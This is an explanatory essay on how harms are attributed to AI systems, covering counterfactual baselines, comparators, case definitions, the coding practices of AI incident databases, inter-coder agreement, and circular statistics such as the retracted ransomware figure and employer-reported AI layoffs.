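# Attributing real-world harms to AI systems: baselines, cause coding and counterfactual methods

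## What does it mean to say that an AI system caused a harm?

Attributing harm to artificial intelligence means working out whether an AI system caused a particular death, injury or loss, and how much harm of that kind AI systems cause overall. Several kinds of institution now do some of this work. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, collects news stories, court filings and similar documents, which its editors call reports, and groups those about the same event into one incident. To count as an incident, an event must involve an allegation that an AI system played a part in harm or near harm. Courts hear suits over individual injuries, and companies publish figures about their own products. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, although Mengesha, Owen and colleagues find such duties narrow and scattered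 across jurisdictions in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026).

People who quote the resulting totals tend to say that AI "caused" the harms. The word covers several different claims, which are easier to tell apart with an invented example. A company releases a chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, and a million people use it for a year. In that year, 100 of them die of sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that hospitals can often stop if the patient arrives early. Based on the users' ages and health, statisticians would have expected 90 such deaths if the chatbot had never existed.

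### Present, involved, necessary, to blame

One of the hundred users had the assistant on his phone, which establishes only that AI was present. He may never have asked it about anything but his knee. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell the archive's editors to leave out stories to which AI is "merely adjacent". They give the example of a company whose AI programme exposed employees' data through conventional access controls, with AI playing no part in the leak.

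Now suppose he described his fever to the assistant two days before he died, and it told him to rest and drink water. The assistant was then involved, because its answer was part of the chain of events. But he may have been someone who never went to hospital for anything, in which case the answer made no difference to whether he died.

The claim that he would have lived without the assistant is much stronger. Lawyers call this the but-for test, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* describes it as by far the dominant explicit test of factual cause in Anglo-American tort and criminal law. The test is appealing because people care whether an act made a difference, but it depends on what would have happened if he had never opened the app, which nobody observed. Atherton and McGregor use a loose version to decide what enters the archive. They ask whether the specific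 harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system, so every incident in the archive already reflects somebody's but-for judgement.

The but-for test is also known to fail when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. Suppose the assistant told him to stay at home, a nurse on the telephone independently told him the same, and either answer alone would have kept him there. He would still have died if only one of them had given that advice, so by the but-for test neither was a cause. Courts reject that result, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the law holds two culpable people liable when each does enough to bring about the harm. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) treats responsibility for shared causes as a matter of degree, so that each voter bears less responsibility for an election won 11–0 than for one won 6–5.

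*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* treats blame as a separate claim from causation, one that depends on what the agent knew. A company that ignored warnings about its fever advice may deserve different blame from one that could not have foreseen the error, even if the advice caused a death in both cases. American negligence law is similar. Besides factual causation, it generally requires a duty, a breach of that duty, a close enough connection to the injury, and damages (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*). An AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault. Yet when Nguyen and colleagues gave 199 American mock jurors stories of accidents involving AI, 36% put some of the fault on the system itself. After the researchers explained that it could bear none, jurors moved some of that share onto the victim or the person using the AI in 27% to 73%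 of the verdicts that had blamed the system, depending on how the shift is measured.

People can sometimes separate blame from but-for dependence, or whether the harm would have happened without a given actor. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, had participants read about a theft from bank accounts and score a human user and an AI system from 0 to 100. When the user ordered the hacking and the AI carried it out, participants blamed the user far more (87 against 47) but saw no clear difference in how much the theft had depended on each. When the AI itself chose hacking as a way to make money, they gave it more of the blame and also judged it more necessary to the outcome. The story was fictional, and the results show how people judge, not how they should. But they suggest that readers of a story about software acting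 on its own can move from "it was to blame" to "the harm would not have happened otherwise" without noticing.

### One death or a hundred

Everything so far concerns one man. A health ministry would instead ask how many more people die because the assistant exists. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates the difference between the two questions with a lawsuit in which more than three thousand women said that Lipitor, Pfizer's cholesterol drug, had given them diabetes. The women had to show that Lipitor can cause diabetes, and then that it had caused theirs. The court held that nobody had established that it can at doses of 10 to 40 milligrams, and left the question open at 80. In the two test cases, the court found no adequate proof that the drug was responsible, and Pfizer won.

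For the health assistant, the ministry's question has an answer. The baseline is the harm to expect if the suspected cause had been absent, here 90 deaths, and the excess is the observed harm minus the baseline: 100 − 90 = 10. *Public Health Impact of Extremely Low-Frequency Electromagnetic Fields* states the ideal behind any such subtraction, which is the same population with only its exposure changed and everything else about it held constant. (A yearly toll that averages 90 will reach 100 or more about one year in six by luck alone. Assume here that luck played no part.)

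No record shows which ten people would otherwise have lived. All hundred death certificates give sepsis as the cause, and fevers appear throughout the chat logs. A closer look at each case would help, but only up to a point. Dawid and Musio point out that when a court asks whether Lipitor caused a woman's diabetes, it already knows that she took the drug and that she fell ill. The uncertainty is about the relation between the two. For the same reason, *The Probability of Causation* (2017) rates the testimony of epidemiologists, who study groups, as indirect evidence at best about any one person.

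Excess deaths measure net harm, which is the harm caused minus the harm prevented, so an excess of ten does not show how many deaths the assistant caused. Suppose that 90 users would have died without the assistant. It sent 15 of them to hospital, where they survived, but it wrongly reassured 25 other users, who died as a result. The total is then 90 − 15 + 25 = 100 deaths. The gross harm, or harm caused, is 25 deaths, while the net harm is 10. If the assistant had instead caused 15 deaths and prevented 25, the total would be 80. It would then appear to save lives, but the families of the 15 people whose deaths it caused would still have a legitimate grievance.

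Bad advice may also have killed a few of the 75 in March who would otherwise have died of sepsis in October. *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* separates people who would have escaped the disease without the exposure from people whose disease it helped cause but who would have fallen ill before the end of the study even without it. Subtracting yearly totals misses the second group entirely, and *The methodology of quantitative risk assessment studies* warns that leaving it out can make a large difference. So it is unsafe to infer "a one-in-ten chance that the assistant killed this man" from "ten in a hundred". With 25 users wrongly reassured, the chance is one in four, even without counting anyone whose death the assistant only hastened.

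### Compared with what?

The baseline of 90 assumed a world without the assistant, but that assumption doesn't specify what people there would do about their fevers. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) repeats a prominent definition under which a decision harms a person if and only if she would have been better off without it. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies what happens instead. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) therefore defines harm relative to an alternative that whoever is asking must choose, because the mathematics doesn't determine one. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also requires the outcome to fall below a default level of well-being, which may vary with the context. On that view, a user who got worse advice than a specialist would have given was not necessarily harmed if she could not have expected a specialist's advice.

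The comparator is the alternative that an analyst chooses to compare the AI system with, and the answer depends on that choice. Suppose the figure of 90 deaths is for people with no tool, relying only on their own judgement. If the same million people had used an ordinary search engine, there might have been 80 deaths, because anyone who searched for fever and confusion would have found advice to go to hospital on the first page of results.

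| Comparator | Deaths expected | The assistant's 100 deaths are |
|---|---|---|
| No tool | 90 | 10 more |
| A search engine | 80 | 20 more |
| A nurse on the telephone | 70 | 30 more |
| Last year's version of the assistant | 112 | 12 fewer |

Every row covers the same hundred deaths. The figures are invented, but a gap between having no tool and having a search engine is realistic enough. In *Relationship between diagnostic accuracy and self-confidence among medical students*, the students got 63.6% of diagnoses right unaided and 76.2% with Google.

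Real studies have to make the same choice of comparator. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and randomly assigned them either a chatbot or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most meant an internet search or their own knowledge. The people without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the chatbot group's odds of naming a relevant condition. The trial tested GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old, so the result is no guide to current chatbots, but the comparator is clearly people's ordinary habits. In other studies, a label can obscure the comparator. The control group in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) is called "No AI", and someone who read only that label would think its members had worked unaided, when they could use Google with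 the AI features switched off.

Search engines are also changing. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) used browsing sessions without an AI assistant as its comparison group, but some searches in those sessions still returned an AI-written answer on the results page. Comparisons with a search engine now need to specify whether it provides AI-written answers.

### How a death gets into the count

The count of 100 observed deaths depends on the case definition, the written rule for which events to include. "Users who died of sepsis during the year" gives 100. "Users who died of any infection" would give more, against a higher baseline. "Users who died of sepsis because the assistant misled them" would give fewer, but this definition is flawed because no such death could happen in a world without the assistant. The baseline is therefore zero by definition, and every case counts as excess. This definition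 also leaves the 15 people whom the assistant saved out of the calculation.

Ascertainment, the process by which people find and record cases, determines what share of the true cases is counted. If 100 users die of sepsis in each of two years, perhaps 12 of the first year's deaths reach a newspaper or a court, because a relative happened to look through the user's phone. The first lawsuit prompts more relatives to look, and the count rises to 30 in the second year, although the number of deaths is the same.

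Exposure is the opportunity for harm, which an analyst might measure in users, conversations or miles driven. If an assistant grows from one million users to two million, and sepsis deaths among its users rise from 100 to 160, deaths have risen by 60% but the rate has fallen from 100 per million users to 80. Mengesha and colleagues object to raw incident counts because the counts combine how readily people report harm, how widely people use AI, and how often a given amount of use causes harm.

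Circular attribution means selecting cases because someone judged that AI caused the harm, then using the number of cases as evidence that AI causes it. If a campaigner collects only the 12 deaths that relatives blame on the assistant, then cites them to show that the assistant kills, the campaigner is presenting the relatives' opinion as a finding.

### Who uses the numbers

Counts of this sort inform decisions about laws, products and money. Mengesha and colleagues interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and safety, who wanted better estimates for purposes including government research, advocacy, making the case for spending on AI governance, and revising the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. Atherton and McGregor's archive also records responses to single incidents, including fines, recalls, court orders, compensation, updated models and new review procedures.

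These users need different figures. An engineer looking for the fault in the health assistant needs the 25 wrongly reassured users and their transcripts, and has little use for the net 10. A ministry deciding whether to withdraw the product needs the net figure measured against what people would go back to using. That is probably a search engine, which makes the net figure 20. A widow's lawyer needs evidence about one man, which neither total provides. A research funder who sees press-reported deaths rise from 12 to 30 may fund a study of an increase that did not happen.

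## How do AI incident databases decide that AI was involved?

Most public totals of AI harm come from a few collections of news stories. Editors or language models read the stories and judge whether each one fits a definition. The two best-known collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. When Mengesha and colleagues compared them in 2026, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents. The OECD monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards, its term for events in which AI could plausibly lead to harm.

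Both databases probably draw on mostly the same news, so part of the gap must come from how each records a story as an entry. In one example from Atherton and McGregor's guide for the first database's editors, a local newspaper reports that a robotaxi blocked an ambulance.

### An editor's five questions

The story reaches the AI Incident Database only if somebody sends it in. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, 123 named people had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions, and most contributors seem to submit an article because they happened to read it. An editor then asks five questions, which Atherton and McGregor set out in version 2 of the guide, dated October 2026:

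1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of them?
2. Does the source establish that an AI system played a part, even if nobody knows which model?
3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Did somebody or something suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The robotaxi passes because, under the guide, interfering with an emergency response is usually enough. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of people fails the fourth question unless it also has a more serious result, such as interrupting emergency care. Near misses count when something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it is a near miss if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down.

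The third question is the database's loose but-for test, which a system can meet without being the only cause or even the main one. Atherton and McGregor call a system that passes "implicated", and they warn editors that the word does not mean that the developer broke the law or that anyone has proved a technical defect. A system that worked exactly as designed can also be implicated, such as a voice generator that a fraudster uses to clone a voice and trick a pensioner. Deliberate misuse is common in the database. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) describes a set of 1,498 classified incidents in which malicious actors account for 567, more than any other category.

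Editors indicate any remaining doubt in the wording of an entry. They add "allegedly" or "reportedly" to the title when an accusation comes from a pending lawsuit. They can state a violation outright if a court or regulator formally finds one, but they keep "allegedly" after a settlement without an admission. Under the guide's governing principle, the database records documented allegations and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". Editors can reclassify or remove an entry if later reporting discredits the evidence that AI played a part.

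If a regulator opens an investigation into the blocked ambulance a month later, its notice becomes a second report under the same incident, and the incident count stays at one.

### A language model's three labels

The OECD's monitor uses software instead of volunteers. Event Registry, a news-tracking service, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the roughly 1,000 events a day that carry AI tags, such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". OpenAI's models carry out the remaining steps, using a method that the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* dates to November 2024.

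First, GPT-4o mini reads a summary of each event and discards those that look irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify the individual articles in the same way, and the results can override the summary's classification. For example, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, the summary and details such as the type and severity of harm from three articles by prominent outlets. It also compares the new event with the ten most similar entries already in the monitor to determine whether it belongs with any of them.

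The OECD reports finding around 10 incidents and hazards a day in one passage and 30 in another. Its description includes no human review of entries, and the OECD says it does not independently verify the news it uses.

The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. The OECD warns that articles published later are likely to appear as separate events. The regulator's notice about the ambulance could therefore easily become a second entry in the monitor, whereas the AI Incident Database would file it under the existing incident.

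A third collection, the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), relies on curators, as the AI Incident Database does. As its name indicates, it covers controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automated systems as well as AI. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one of its cases, in which a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun and armed police handcuffed the student.

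Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, merged all three collections. They used a language model to screen the OECD's reports again for whether harm had occurred and whether AI had contributed, rather than relying on the OECD's labels. After removing duplicates, they had 9,001 incidents from 2016 onwards, 6,129 of which came only from the OECD.

### Labels added afterwards

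Two other projects often appear in the same discussions. Both add labels to incidents that the AI Incident Database has already accepted, and neither collects its own.

The first comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose researchers annotated more than 200 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* list the four elements of CSET's definition of AI harm: an AI system, an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, and a direct link between that harm and the system's behaviour. In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) calls the series of events from deployment to injury the "chain of harm", and says that there is no AI harm without a direct link between what the system did and what happened.

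This definition excludes many incidents. The annotators looked at 28 incidents in transport and storage, and 21 met it. In health and social work, 7 of 15 did. Some of the rest may have failed because they involved no AI system or no real harm, so the drop does not measure the causal requirement alone. Hoffmann notes that CSET did not choose these incidents at random, so the share that would fail across the whole database may be different.

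The second project, the MIT AI Incident Tracker, rates how bad each incident was. According to its *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports on an incident and scores it in 13 categories of harm, from physical injury to privacy, on a five-step scale from "negligible" to "catastrophic". Ten of the categories are based on CSET's work. The tracker's makers added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. One incident can score in several categories, so adding up the categories counts some incidents more than once.

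The tool began as a project by Simon Mylius, who explains in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) that it called the model twice for each incident. The first call summarised the reports and listed the harms. The second rated their severity from that list alone, because commentary in the original articles had been distorting the ratings. This shields the rating from journalists' opinions, but an error in the list can still affect it.

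*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* describes data in which each type of harm has three severity scores, for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the incident. Researchers who count severe harms therefore have to decide whether to include those that no report described, so two of them could publish different totals from the same data.

### One recommendation algorithm, three answers

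Incident 348 in the AI Incident Database shows how much the decision about AI involvement depends on the definitions used. It concerns a report that YouTube's recommendation algorithm showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's legitimacy than to people who did not.

The answer to the but-for question depends on what counts as the harm. The lopsided recommendations would plainly not have existed without the algorithm. It is much less clear whether people would still have come to believe something false, or politics would still have grown more bitter, because keen sceptics might have searched for the same videos. In *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) concede that it is unclear whether the people who received the recommendations were directly harmed. They say that the database takes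 a broad approach to such cases and indexes them anyway.

Under version 2 of the guide, an editor could well keep Incident 348 out of the incident count today, although neither the algorithm nor the evidence has changed. The guide tells editors to treat a statistical disparity without identifiable events as an "issue", the database's term for a hazard, until somebody can identify the underlying incidents.

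The OECD's definition is easier to satisfy. It covers any event in which AI "directly or indirectly leads to" one of several listed harms, including violations of human rights and harm to communities. "Indirectly" can include harm that AI causes by influencing viewers. But the label depends on how journalists wrote the story. The monitor would probably record an incident if most of the articles said that the recommendations had damaged trust in the election, and a hazard if most said that they could damage it.

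A CSET annotator has to identify somebody who was harmed and link the harm directly to the algorithm. A strict annotator would probably reject this case because a viewer had to click on a recommended video, watch it and believe it before any damage could occur. A more lenient annotator might count exposure to the videos as a harm, since the taxonomy allows for intangible harms.

The three definitions differ in what they test, not only in how strict they are. The but-for question is whether the system made a difference, while CSET's is how closely the system's behaviour connects to the harm. These questions can lead to different decisions in the earlier case of the man with sepsis whom both a chatbot and a nurse told to stay at home. An editor who applied the but-for question literally would leave his case out, since the nurse's advice would have kept him at home anyway. An annotator who traced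 the chain from the chatbot's answer to his death could include it.

### Do the coders agree?

When the rules leave this much to judgement, it matters whether different coders apply them the same way. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two coders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha uses a similar scale. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports tentative ones.

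Jiao and colleagues had two people independently code 1,331 incidents involving children, mostly drawn from the OECD monitor, and measured the coders' agreement on a random 150 before they resolved their disagreements. Allmendinger and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to code all their incidents, compared its coding with a person's on 100 of them, and had a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, recode a tenth.

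| Coders | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two people (Jiao and colleagues) | Category of harm | 0.73 (alpha) |
| Two people | How the system failed | 0.67 (alpha) |
| Two people | Whether to flag a plausible worst case | 0.58 (kappa) |
| A person and a model (Allmendinger and colleagues) | All labels together | 0.92 (kappa) |
| Two models | Type of risk | 0.88–0.90 (kappa) |
| Two models | Who deployed the system | 0.66–0.84 (kappa) |

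The lowest figure is the most relevant here. Jiao and colleagues' coders used the worst-case flag when they could not confirm from the reports that harm had fully occurred, which is close to the OECD's distinction between an incident and a hazard.

Language models seem to label incident records about as well as people do. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), two annotators and a language model labelled 300 records of how organisations had responded to incidents, and the model's labels overlapped more with each annotator's than the annotators' did with each other. The MIT AI Incident Tracker reports that its model agrees with the consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the figures has not yet been published. Mylius's spot checks of the 2025 version were less favourable, suggesting that the severity ratings of about 20% of incidents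 differed from a human's by one or two points, a large gap on a short scale.

All these checks cover labels on records already in a database. None tested whether two editors given the same news stories would choose the same ones to include. Allmendinger and colleagues' model made similar choices when it screened the OECD's reports, but their 0.92 is for the labels it applied afterwards. Mengesha and colleagues came nearest to such a test when they asked a model and a panel of people which incidents matched two precisely worded questions. The model's answers fell within the range of the people's. They call this a sanity check, because two questions are too few to prove much.

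The databases publish little evidence of how reliably they classify incidents. Two CSET annotators classify every incident independently, but the AI Incident Database's page on the taxonomy gives no agreement figure. Paeth and colleagues report that better definitions and examples reduced the variation between annotators but didn't eliminate it. For the classifier that the OECD's monitor used before November 2024, *Event Registry data* reports a score of 90 out of 100 for detecting incidents, which combines false alarms and misses, and 57 for identifying the type of harm. The score of 90 is hard to apply to real news because 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents, whereas the current monitor keeps only one to three in every hundred events it examines. When real incidents are that rare, false alarms can much more easily outnumber them. The OECD's description of the current method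 gives no accuracy figures.

Better agreement between coders would not show whether AI caused the harm either. Allmendinger and colleagues told their coders to use only the database record and its linked articles, and to count a harm alleged in a lawsuit as reported. That is sensible for coding documents, but if an article wrongly blames a chatbot for a death, two careful coders will make the same mistake and their kappa will go up. Paeth and colleagues accept that it may never be possible to establish what would have happened without the system, even where the law requires companies to report.

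### Why let allegations in?

Paeth and colleagues think this uncertainty shouldn't stop anyone from reporting incidents, and point out that it hasn't stopped reporting in aviation or cybersecurity. Their database is meant to make similar incidents less likely, and for that purpose speed matters more than proof. Suppose five families say in the same month that a chatbot talked a relative out of going to hospital. An engineer can read the five conversations now, while a court might take years to decide what caused the first death. If an allegation turns out to be false, an editor can correct the entry, but waiting for proof might let the fault go on hurting people.

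Few cases reach a database in the first place. Mengesha and colleagues point out that somebody must first detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure, record it and disclose it. A shocking chatbot reply in English has a good chance of passing all four steps, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English has very little, because the victims may never find out. Requiring proof of causation would make an already incomplete record even less complete, and would probably exclude more of the harms that are hard to notice.

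This argument is convincing for an archive that people search for warnings, but much weaker for one whose entries are counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for 2025 US cases in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They got 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and broader stories. The same search of the AI Incident Database gave 12 matches, of which six were individual cases, three were safety tests and three were broader stories. Using a model, they estimated that those 12 entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two of the broader stories, so one entry can represent a single death or tens of thousands of conversations.

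Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless think that a database that overcounts some incidents is likely to give a reasonable lower bound for most forms of harm, because so much harm goes unreported. This is plausible for the postcodes, but it is true only if the database misses more real cases than it includes entries in which AI made no difference, and neither number is known. It could be false for a harm that attracts heavy press coverage and many lawsuits.

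The other drawback is that the total leaves out the caution in each entry. An editor can put "allegedly" in 1,460 titles, but a count of 1,460 incidents doesn't include that qualification. Allmendinger and colleagues begin by describing the about 9,000 incidents on public record as cases where AI "directly or indirectly caused harm". Near the end, in an ethics statement, they say that the databases contain allegations as well as established facts. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* is more careful. It specifies the source of the reports in its title and examines how the share of coverage moves between 14 themes. Atherton and McGregor ask researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible measure of exposure and explain what the database is likely to have missed.

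## How can a count of AI harms become circular?

A count of AI harms is circular when someone cites it as proof of the same causal judgement that was used to select its cases. People seldom do this on purpose. Coders usually record the judgement early, as a label or a spreadsheet entry, and readers of the final number cannot see it. The coders may have copied it from an article, inferred it from a typical sign of AI, accepted it from someone with a stake in the answer, or taken it from a story that repeated an older count.

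### Copying the verdict from an article

The OECD's incident monitor has an entry titled *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth*, which groups ten articles from five days in November 2025. A language model wrote the entry's summary, which says that lawsuits and reports "allege" that chatbots contributed to suicides and severe psychological harm. The model also wrote the explanation of why the entry counts as an incident, which states as fact that ChatGPT's use "has directly led to harms". The harms it lists are conspiracy theories and help with eating disorders, which seem to come from an India Today article about leaked chats and have little to do with the deaths in the title.

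Two of the ten articles are opinion pieces, according to their headlines. The model's output attributed "a pivotal role" to AI in harms including several suicides, based on a Pocono Record column that called for action on chatbots and mental health. Its output for another article cited "a direct or indirect causal link", based on OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT users show signs of a manic or psychotic crisis every week. The estimate can't establish a causal link, because it has no baseline and some of those people would have been in crisis anyway.

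Two local television stations, KRCR and KVII, ran articles under the same headline about whether chatbots were helping or hurting young Americans. The model answered the question twice. For KRCR's version, it wrote that lawsuits alleged chatbots had contributed to suicides, and then that this "constitutes direct harm to health".

The model sorts news by what the articles say, as designed, and the OECD warns that entries do not represent its official views. But because the model's only input is articles, its entries can at best record what journalists, columnists and plaintiffs believe. Anyone who cites the number of such entries to show that chatbots cause suicides is citing those beliefs, even if they turn out to be correct.

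### Inferring AI from a typical sign

Chatbots are known for inventing court cases, so a legal brief that cites a non-existent case now looks like a chatbot's work. On 4 December 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court decided *State v. Smith*, a criminal appeal in which one brief cited two fictitious cases. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #22* (2026), the lawyer admitted that she had not checked the citations properly and could not explain where they came from, but she denied using generative AI to write the passage. The court struck out the citations and referred her to its disciplinary counsel, but it made no finding about where the citations came from.

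The company Axis Intelligence nevertheless listed the case among 48 incidents in its tracker of AI failures and named generative AI as the system involved, though the same entry accurately recorded the lawyer's denial. Axis's published rules exclude judgments that identify false citations without establishing their origin, so it should have left this case out. The rules also describe an automated check that must produce an exact quotation from the document. Newsroom America points out that a quotation proves only that the words are in the document, so someone still has to check whether they support the category. Nobody outside Axis knows whether a model, a software rule or an editor was responsible for including the case.

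False citations can still be a useful sign of AI use. In March 2026 the Nebraska Supreme Court ruled on a divorce appeal whose brief was full of fictitious cases and invented quotations. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan*, an entry in another tracker, puts the number of problematic authorities at 22. The husband's lawyer denied using AI and blamed a cracked laptop screen and a mix-up between drafts. The court's opinion, *Prososki v. Regan*, calls the material "potentially AI-generated" but does not decide whether he used AI, because the analysis would be the same either way. Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026) dropped the "potentially" from its headline. This was apparently correct, since Divorce.law, a legal website relaying a local television report, says the lawyer later admitted in an affidavit that he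 had drafted the brief with a generative AI tool.

A tracker that counts every fake citation as AI-generated may be right most of the time, and its total may be close to the truth. But it can't show what share of fake citations come from AI, because this method sets that share at 100%. Courts won't often settle the question either. Lawyers must check citations whatever their source, so judges have little reason to find out who or what invented them. A tracker limited to cases where a judge found that AI was used would have missed *Prososki* in March.

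A researcher could avoid this presumption by recording every non-existent case cited in a sample of briefs, whatever its origin, for several years before and after chatbots became common. If chatbots made no difference, the rate would stay flat.

### Accepting the cause from somebody with a stake

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a 10 April 2025 working paper by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, reported that 80.83% of recorded ransomware attacks came from criminals who use AI. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management, and the other two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity vendor.

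The percentage comes from a table of eight criminal groups that the paper calls "AI-enabled". LockBit has 815 attacks, RansomHub 548, Akira 314, and so on down to FunkSec with 74. Together the eight groups account for 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks in the data, or 80.83%. The total includes every attack by a labelled group, whether or not anyone had found that a particular attack used AI. The executive summary says that "AI drives 80% of the ransomware attacks", which is a claim about the attacks rather than the groups.

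The count therefore depends on how the eight groups got their labels, and the table's footnotes offer little support for them. For LockBit, RansomHub, ALPHV/BlackCat and BlackBasta, the footnotes cite advisories from the US government's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware* (Gooding, 2025) reports that none of the agency's advisories cited in the paper mentions AI. Those four groups account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of the supposedly AI-driven total. The source for Akira is a web page whose title describes the group as "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025", although the paper describes its data as covering 2023 and 2024.

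Of the eight, only FunkSec has a footnoted source whose title describes AI-powered ransomware as already existing. Counting FunkSec alone would give 74 attacks, or 2.6%. This gives an idea of how much the count depends on which groups are labelled AI-powered, though it isn't a better estimate, since other groups may well use AI without anyone noticing. Siegel and colleagues also use the term loosely elsewhere in the paper, giving WannaCry and NotPetya, two self-spreading programs from 2017, as examples of AI-powered attacks.

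A security vendor gains when customers believe that attackers have a frightening new weapon, which is a reason to check its evidence but not to assume the evidence is false. Security companies, including the source on FunkSec, provide much of what the public knows about ransomware groups, so ignoring every source with a commercial interest would leave very little to count. The problem here was that outsiders could not see how the researchers had decided that a group used AI. Techzine reports that several specialists made this complaint.

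The figure went largely unchallenged in public for months. On 11 September 2025, Sivesind (2025) wrote on a trade site, in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, that the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and that the statistic "isn't theoretical". MIT Sloan said in the title of a blog post promoting the paper that 80% of ransomware attacks now use AI (quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*). Then two well-known security researchers criticised the paper: Kevin Beaumont called it "absolutely ridiculous", and Marcus Hutchins mocked its methods. Gooding reported the criticism on 30 October, and by the next day MIT had taken the paper offline. TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* describes this as a forced withdrawal. MIT Sloan kept the blog post but gave it a more neutral title.

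### Citing a story back to itself

By then the number appeared to have several sources. Rosenquist (2025) had repeated it on a security blog in September, adding that criminals' adoption of AI "has outpaced predictions". Someone checking the claim in early October could have found a university paper, a university blog post and trade press articles. These agreed because they all relied on the same eight labels, some of which were based on vendors' web pages.

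Incident databases are open to the same problem because they are built from news. In *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project published on the AI Incident Database's blog, Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024) note that news reports are one of the main ways the public learns of AI incidents, and warn that nobody can extrapolate the total number of incidents from the database. The MIT AI Risk Initiative publishes its AI Incident Tracker's classifications of the database's reports on a page titled *How is AI harming us?*, and its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) offers the data to policymakers and researchers for tracking trends.

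If a journalist cites the tracker as evidence that AI harms are mounting, the article rests on earlier articles. An editor could then add the new article to the database as another report, and a reader might take the newspaper, the database and the MIT page for three independent sources. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the tracker, acknowledges that the underlying reports are voluntary and that sampling bias is inevitable, but people who cite the number rarely repeat these warnings. The page's title is also a question about harm in the world, which press reports can answer only in part.

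### Layoffs that employers blame on AI

Of all AI harms, job losses probably have the most regular official-looking statistic. Every month Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, adds up the job cuts US employers announced and sorts them by the reasons the employers gave. In November 2026 employers named AI as a reason for 20,992 of 75,321 cuts, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). That brought the AI total to 142,393 for the year and 214,218 since 2023.

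Human Resources Director notes that these are employers' stated reasons and that nobody has verified them. Other sources are less careful. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report October 2025* (2025) calls AI the "second-most cited factor" but, in the same sentence, describes it as "leading to" the cuts. Communicate's headline for the annual figure, *AI was directly behind 55,000 layoffs in 2025* (2025), doesn't mention that the reasons came from employers.

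Taken on its own terms, the count shows a striking change between 2025 and 2026:

| January to November | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts for which employers cited AI | 54,694 | 142,393 | +160% |
| All other announced cuts | 1,116,127 | 550,117 | −51% |
| Total | 1,170,821 | 692,510 | −41% |
| AI's share of the total | 4.7% | 20.6% | |

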